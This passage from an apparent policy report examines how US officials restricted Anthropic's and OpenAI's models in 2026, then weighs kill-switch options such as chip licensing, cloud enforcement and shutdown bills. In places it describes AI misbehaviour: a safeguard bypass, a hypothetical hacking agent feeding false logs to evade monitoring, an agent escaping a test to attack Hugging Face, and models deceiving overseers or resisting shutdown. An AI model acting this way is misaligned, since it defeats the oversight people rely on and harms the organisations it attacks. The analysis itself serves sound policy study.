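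Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

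Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

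In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for future models. The Hindustan Times quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and almost anything could count as a change of circumstances.

### The reasons officials gave and withheld

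In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said officials had described their specific evidence only orally.

That evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software flaws. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

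Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre, had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

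If those results are right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this skill from attackers. But officials may have been worried about the next bypass. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon findings convinced them that more dangerous bypasses were imminent. That fear was reasonable, since Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and tests of the first bypass on weaker models don't show that it was unfounded. Nearly all the public technical evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The government could have strengthened its case by publishing an estimate of how likely a wider bypass was.

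In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office dated 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would have to happen for him to lift the order, and offered to hear the answers in a classified session. A company that doesn't know what would end an order has to negotiate, because it doesn't know what to comply with.

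Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the type of letter Lutnick used doesn't require such a review.

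### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick had sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Here the department relied partly on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

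Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the problem with applying this law to an AI model. The government's argument needs three steps:

1. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even inside the United States.
2. Fable 5 is controlled technology.
3. Letting a foreigner use Fable 5 releases it.

The third step is doubtful because users see a model's replies but never its weights or source code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The government could answer that foreign companies can train a copy of a model on its replies, a process called distillation. But with enough effort, engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States still doesn't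 cover finished programs.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority more plausible. A model's weights are clearly technology, and a reply that helps someone build a cyber weapon might be too. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and dangerous replies would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

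A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never rule on the challenge.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for AI safety because it sorts users by nationality rather than by the danger they pose. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have complied with the order and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. A developer would apparently need no licence for its American staff to use a dangerous model internally.

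### The delay of GPT-5.6

Thirteen days after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the government's first request that an American company restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the launch on 26 June with a preview for around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer. The company cooperated but said publicly that this "kind of government access process" shouldn't become the long-term default (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

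CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and the company announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the official added that companies alone decide when to release their models.

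That was an accurate description of the executive order, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market. Kessler made the connection himself when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary route.

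### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, argued that this was licensing under another name. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that developers of the most capable models now needed the government's approval in practice, although nobody knew what would earn it. By nobody he meant officials as well. (He prefaced the essay with a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of OpenAI, which the restrictions affected directly.)

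Ball thinks delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. He also thinks delay can make models less safe, because developers improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while only a few institutions have access. Reserving the strongest models for the government and large companies would also concentrate power in already powerful organisations. Ball accepts that the dangers are serious, and blames the officials and allies who had spent the previous year playing them down.

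He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public in July, before the framework was ready. The outcome still supports his main complaint, because no outsider could name the requirement that either model had met. Anthropic's new classifier presumably helped, but no published rule had required one.

Unknown criteria also give developers less reason to invest in safety. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $400 million, and better safeguards would cost $60 million. If the company knows what officials require, it might expect the safeguards to cut the chance of a shutdown from 25% to 5%. That saves an expected $80 million (0.2 × $400 million), so it pays for them. If it can only guess at the requirements, it might expect the chance to fall only to 20%, which saves an expected $20 million, less than the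 safeguards cost. A company that believed officials cared more about friendly relations than about safeguards would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

### The framework that stayed unpublished

The administration finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August a wider group of companies reviewed the finished version at the White House. The companies could not photograph or scan it and had to rely largely on memory afterwards, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

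The public's information about the framework comes from people who attended these meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The framework contains no procedure for publicly reporting incidents, even though OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two weeks before the meeting.

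One reported provision goes further than most laws by limiting developers' employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that many earlier proposals had ignored the risks of internal use. The provision would be an improvement if developers followed it, but outsiders can't check whether they do, or even confirm its wording.

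Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework itself. Asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

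Critics on the left and right wanted the standard made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter rules, argued that a rulebook to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The largest companies had been able to suggest changes to the standard, but smaller developers couldn't read it and feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have the government's approval.

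### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reasons to keep some security testing secret. If they published their hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, whichever suited the developer, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government most. It would also be reckless to publish a working bypass before the developer had fixed it.

These reasons apply to the contents of a test much more than to the rules for using it. An exam board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark. Officials could likewise keep the contents of their AI tests secret while publishing what the tests cover and what result a model needs to pass.

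| Information | Reason for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them | The skills under test and who designed the tests |
| A method of bypassing safeguards | Attackers could copy it | How severe it is on a fixed scale, and the developer's deadline for fixing it |
| The threshold for a covered model | It could reveal weak points in the country's defences | A general description of the level of skill |
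| Evidence behind an order | It could expose intelligence sources | The rule the developer broke and what would end the order |

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how hard it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. Such a score would give officials a basis for leaving a model online, or for explaining why they disagreed with the score. But the companies subject to the scale would be writing it, so the government would need enough expertise to improve or reject it.

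### The condition of CAISI

That expertise should come from CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months.

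The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the administration hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Ball wrote that the rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the announcement of Mythos, and could not even communicate with other agencies. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director (Bennet, 2026, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

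The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn it changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

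Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, and it plainly needs both. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. A centre that reports to the White House could also face pressure to find a danger in the model of a company the president dislikes. Publishing its results would make either kind of interference easier to detect. The House science committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for an administration to dismantle the centre quietly.

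### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The fear of political motives had a basis in an earlier dispute, when the government penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. In 2024 the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Ball in the Hindustan Times, the Trump administration expanded the contract in 2025 on the same terms. It later asked Anthropic to delete a clause that barred the use of Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk.

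Anthropic would not give up its limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for foreign companies it suspects of espionage, such as Huawei, and had never applied it to an American company.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument behind it. Armed forces need to know that a system will work when they use it, and a supplier that can restrict or alter its product might do so during an operation. Within the law, decisions about how to fight belong to elected leaders and the officers they command, and a company's executives have no mandate to overrule them.

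Anthropic argued that the label was punishment for its public position on AI safety, that the government had denied it due process and that no statute authorised the action. It warned the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, possibly billions. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and it soon signed a contract with OpenAI. Since OpenAI says it has the same two limits, the limits alone may not explain why the government treated Anthropic so harshly.

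The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

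The majority's reasoning is a problem for safety standards because developers enforce their safeguards by keeping some control over a model after selling access to it, for example by updating classifiers or cutting off customers who misuse it. If the government treats this control as a threat, developers that want military contracts have a reason to give it up. In the earlier model, the designation raises G, the developer's gain from dropping a rule. But the ruling is about what the military may refuse to buy, and it doesn't stop Anthropic from imposing the same limits on other customers.

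When Commerce shut down Fable 5, Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans then to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, which made the order look like part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against that interpretation, since OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. A published standard would have let people compare the models and judge the order for themselves.

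### Rules for the enforcer

In June the government held all five functions. Commerce officials decided what was acceptable, could change their minds, judged whether Anthropic complied, stopped the model and threatened prosecution. Anthropic couldn't overrule, dismiss or defund any of them, so this was independent enforcement in the sense used so far. But it shared a weakness with a developer's own framework, because the officials could change the standard they were enforcing. Anyone could compare the old and new texts when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas almost nobody can notice when officials change an unpublished standard, so they face almost no consequences for changing it.

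With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before 9 June whether Fable 5 was likely to pass. Written reasons would have shown whether the same objection applied to other companies' models. An appeal could have tested whether the Amazon finding justified a worldwide shutdown, although it would have had to be quick, because the episode lasted 18 days. Officials' power to revise the criteria also needs a limit, such as a rule that changes apply to every developer and take effect only after notice.

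Officials should still be able to stop a model in an emergency, such as when it is helping people attack power grids, without waiting for a consultation. A law could let them act at once for a short period, then require them to publish their reasons or let the order lapse. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work roughly this way. A 14-day limit would have required Lutnick to explain the Fable 5 order by 26 June or let it lapse.

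Defenders of the government's action can reply that this power legitimately belongs to an elected government. Voters chose the president and Congress, Congress passed the export control law, and nobody elected the executives of Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials may know things they can't reveal, and voters can remove them if they abuse their power. This is a strong argument against leaving the final decision with developers. Anthropic accepts its main point, since it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

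That argument is weaker as a defense of secrecy, because voters can't judge a standard they have never seen. Trump stated in his published order that it created no licensing requirement for new models, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed one by private letter. The members of Congress who asked for the criteria were also elected, and they came from both parties. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

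## Stopping mechanisms held by chip makers, cloud providers or the state

When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Anthropic's staff switched Claude Fable 5 off. If the staff had refused, officials could have prosecuted the company, but they had no way to switch the model off themselves. Some proposals would give chip makers, cloud providers or public officials part of the means of stopping a model.

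Someone can interrupt an AI system at almost any level, from the electricity supply to the software, and that person often doesn't work for the developer. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect can be narrow or broad at each level. For example, a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

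Under chip licensing, an AI processor runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a short message signed with a secret cryptographic key. In 2024, James Petrie published a design he called offline licensing, in which the chip needs no internet connection.

1. **Preparation.** The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and installs the issuer's public key. The chip can use this key to recognise a genuine signature but not to produce one.
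2. **Issue.** The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number and the chip's identity to the issuer. If the owner meets the conditions, the issuer signs a licence for that chip and that number. It might last 30 days or cover a fixed amount of computation.
3. **Use.** The chip checks the signature and runs at full speed. The owner can't move the licence to another chip or use it twice, because the identity or the number wouldn't match.
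4. **Expiry.** When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its speed.
5. **Renewal.** The chip generates a new number and the owner applies again. The issuer checks the conditions again and can refuse.

The issuer can therefore stop a model by doing nothing. No command has to reach the chips, so a model that had taken over the data centre's network would have no command to block, and officials wouldn't need to know where the chips were.

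The drawback of licensing is delay, because a chip keeps running until its licence expires. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips on 30-day licences that expire at evenly spread times. If the issuer had refused all renewals from the first minute of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, only about 8% of the chips would have stopped by the end. Licences lasting two and a half days would have stopped them all, but each chip would then need 146 renewals a year, and a three-day breakdown at the issuer would stop every chip in the system. Licensing is therefore better suited to halting a training run that takes months than to an emergency.

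Whoever holds the secret signing key can stop the chips. The holder could be the manufacturer, a government, or several parties who must all sign each licence. The key holder need not decide who gets a licence, since a manufacturer could sign for every owner on a government's list.

Much of the underlying technology exists. Processors already check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 chip probably had the security features for a basic version, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat it. A more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) would add a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check how the chip is used. However,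 no manufacturer is publicly known to sell AI chips that stop unless a public body renews their licence, and the chips already in data centres could run without a licence for years.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

Many developers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Cloud enforcement would require these providers to verify who their customers are, report large training runs to the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

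A cloud provider can spot a very large run from its billing records, without reading the customer's data. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. A customer could divide the work among several providers so that none saw a run above the threshold, but a government that received all their records could add the parts together.

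A cloud provider can cut off a customer's service, and today it also decides when to do so, under its contract with the customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had acted without reading the customer's data. Providers can therefore enforce rules against powerful customers, but in this case Microsoft acted on what journalists had found.

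A legal duty to report large training runs has made less progress. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report some of the large models those customers trained. The rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty a year later.

Developers with their own data centres would escape this kind of enforcement. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI also run large ones. A law could extend the reporting duty to these developers, but they would then be reporting on themselves, and nobody outside could cut them off. Cloud providers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and develops competing models, so it could have reasons to be too lenient or too strict with Anthropic.

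Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a cloud provider could easily miss a dangerous model that was already trained. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented hardware. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and hides this from the firm's monitoring by feeding it false logs. The developer can't shut the agent down, because its contract gives it no control over the adapted model or the hardware.

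Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough. Officials would first have to find the right building. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost grid power. If the companies involved refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

### A switch the state has tested and a switch the state holds

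Proposals for AI "kill switches" often confuse switches that outsiders can only test with switches that outsiders can use without the developer's consent. A successful test shows that a developer can stop its model, but the developer may still choose not to. In a lift, for example, city inspectors test the emergency brake, but the building's staff decide when to use it. Firefighters carry a key that lets them take control of the lift whether the staff agree or not.

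Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued in September 2026, was mostly about testing, but it also asked for recommendations on a kill switch, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). An independent verification organization would check on an ongoing basis that the switch works. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down fully (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

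The recommendations that followed in November, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Companies would develop verified plans for shutting down their models. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, they would coordinate these plans with cloud providers, and the plans would cover halting training as well as disabling agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

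The developer would be the first one responsible for containing a dangerous model, and state officials would step in only if it couldn't or wouldn't. Any order they issued would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

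None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In Congress, Sen. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Sen. Rand Paul blocked it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Such a law would help a developer stop a model it otherwise couldn't, but wouldn't force a developer to stop a model it preferred to keep running.

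The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July 2026, would require some AI companies to be able to suspend individual users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

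The company would still have to carry out the order, so the law would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, as DW notes. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum for defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its models could pay this with about 36% of its daily revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

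The federal bill is weaker than California's plan on testing. The department's standards for shutting models down would be voluntary, and it would have to check compliance only after a company reported that it had obeyed an order. It could use its general investigative powers sooner, but if it didn't, officials might not discover a faulty switch until an emergency.

Officials also can't respond to an incident until they hear about it. The federal bill would give companies 15 days to report one, as SB 53 does now. California's panel wants to shorten this to 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. Even a 24-hour deadline would have been too late in the Hugging Face case if it had run from when OpenAI learned of its models' role, because OpenAI learned this only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

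### Abuse and sabotage

A government with the power to stop models could use it for the wrong reasons. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the federal switch. The Fable 5 order had already shown that officials might shut down a model without publishing their evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The action must be proportionate to the incident, the Secretary must explain the order to Congress, and a federal appeals court can review it. But the order stays in force while the company appeals to the Secretary, and an appeal the Secretary doesn't answer within five days is treated as refused. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so officials could keep a model offline without having to justify it again.

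Foreign buyers would have similar worries about chips that depend on an American licence. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in one of its chips. Days later the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, which would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but a hospital in Germany would have good reason to avoid chips that the American government could disable in a trade dispute. Requiring signatures from several countries to change the licensing conditions would reduce this risk, but would make them harder to update.

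Reber's security objection applies more strongly to a remote shutdown command than to offline licences. An attacker who gained control of a command channel could switch off every chip at once. An attacker who stole a licensing key could defeat the control by forging licences, but couldn't immediately stop anyone's chips. To do that, they would have to block renewals until existing licences expired. Longer licences give the issuer more time to recover from such an attack, but they also make the system slower to stop chips in an emergency.

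The model itself may be the attacker. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could falsify the monitoring people rely on to decide whether to stop it, or persuade or deceive the people who would give the order. A switch at the chip or cloud provider helps if the system has compromised only the developer, but someone must still realise that there is a reason to use it.

### Users who depend on the model

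Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the federal bill raises similar concerns about business continuity. Rand Paul raised a related objection to Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, but any software that runs on a large developer's model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

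Stopping a model gradually would reduce the harm. The House bill asks the department to consider slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version before shutting it down. It also asks the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. If the danger came from a model's hacking skills, the developer could block hacking requests and leave the prescription software running. Officials would also be more likely to use the power, since they will hesitate to order a shutdown that disrupts thousands of hospitals.

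Even careful officials cannot prevent all of this disruption. Critical services can prepare by keeping a second supplier's model ready, as hospitals keep backup generators, and a law could require them to do so.

### Models whose weights are public

A shutdown order to a developer has little effect on an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. Rep. Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Rep. Nathaniel Moran, accepts that the bill as written doesn't affect such models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he calls them "a difficult problem" because a developer can't fix a model that other people already have and can change. Al Bayan notes that California's report acknowledges a similar limit for models already running on independent outside servers.

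Cloud providers and chip licence issuers could stop some copies of an open model, because the copies still need hardware to run. A provider could cut off a customer who was using a copy for an attack, if it could identify the customer. A licence issuer would have more difficulty, because the same chip can run both dangerous and harmless models, and refusing its licence would stop both. Small copies might also run on ordinary computers that no licensing scheme covers.

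Once a model's weights are public, there is no single switch that can stop every copy. This limits what stopping mechanisms can do after release and is a reason to check a model before its weights are published.

### Who decides what triggers a shutdown

All these proposals still need someone to write down when to stop a model. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who should use the switch, what it should shut off and when this would be justified.

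Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can act only after an incident, such as a model's unintended conduct causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, also qualifies. Read broadly, this definition could cover an agent that changed a safety setting without permission. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents defying users or escaping tests, so a broad reading could give the Secretary grounds to act against almost any leading developer. The main limit would be the requirement of proportionality.

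Yet the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu cited as a reason to pass it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment. But the bill also defines the companies it covers by the systems they offer to others and earn money from, so it may not apply to an unreleased prototype like the one behind the attack.

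The bill also wouldn't cover the hypothetical hacking agent at the mid-sized firm. The firm, which controls the agent, probably earns too little for the bill to apply, and the developer, which does earn enough, can't stop the agent. In a yearly update, the Secretary could change which companies and systems the bill covers, but only Congress could change the list of incidents.

| Mechanism | Who can carry out the stop | Who decides | Who writes and revises the condition |
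|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licensing | The holder of the signing key | Whoever approves renewals | The designs leave this open |
| Cloud enforcement | The cloud provider | The provider, or an agency if a law gives it the power | The provider's contract today, or a future law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, with yearly updates to its coverage by the Secretary |
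| California's recommendations | The developer, with cloud providers | State officials, if the developer fails to act | The legislature would have to decide |

Giving an outside party control of the stopping mechanism accomplishes little if the developer can still change the condition that triggers it. If a government renewed chip licences only while a developer followed the safety framework it had written for itself, the developer could delete a costly test from the framework, as it can under SB 53, and still qualify for renewal without needing access to the signing key.

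California's panel would avoid this for its baseline standards, which the state would write. Its proposal would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. The disclosures would give officials something to measure, but officials would still have to decide where to set the cap, which the proposal doesn't specify.
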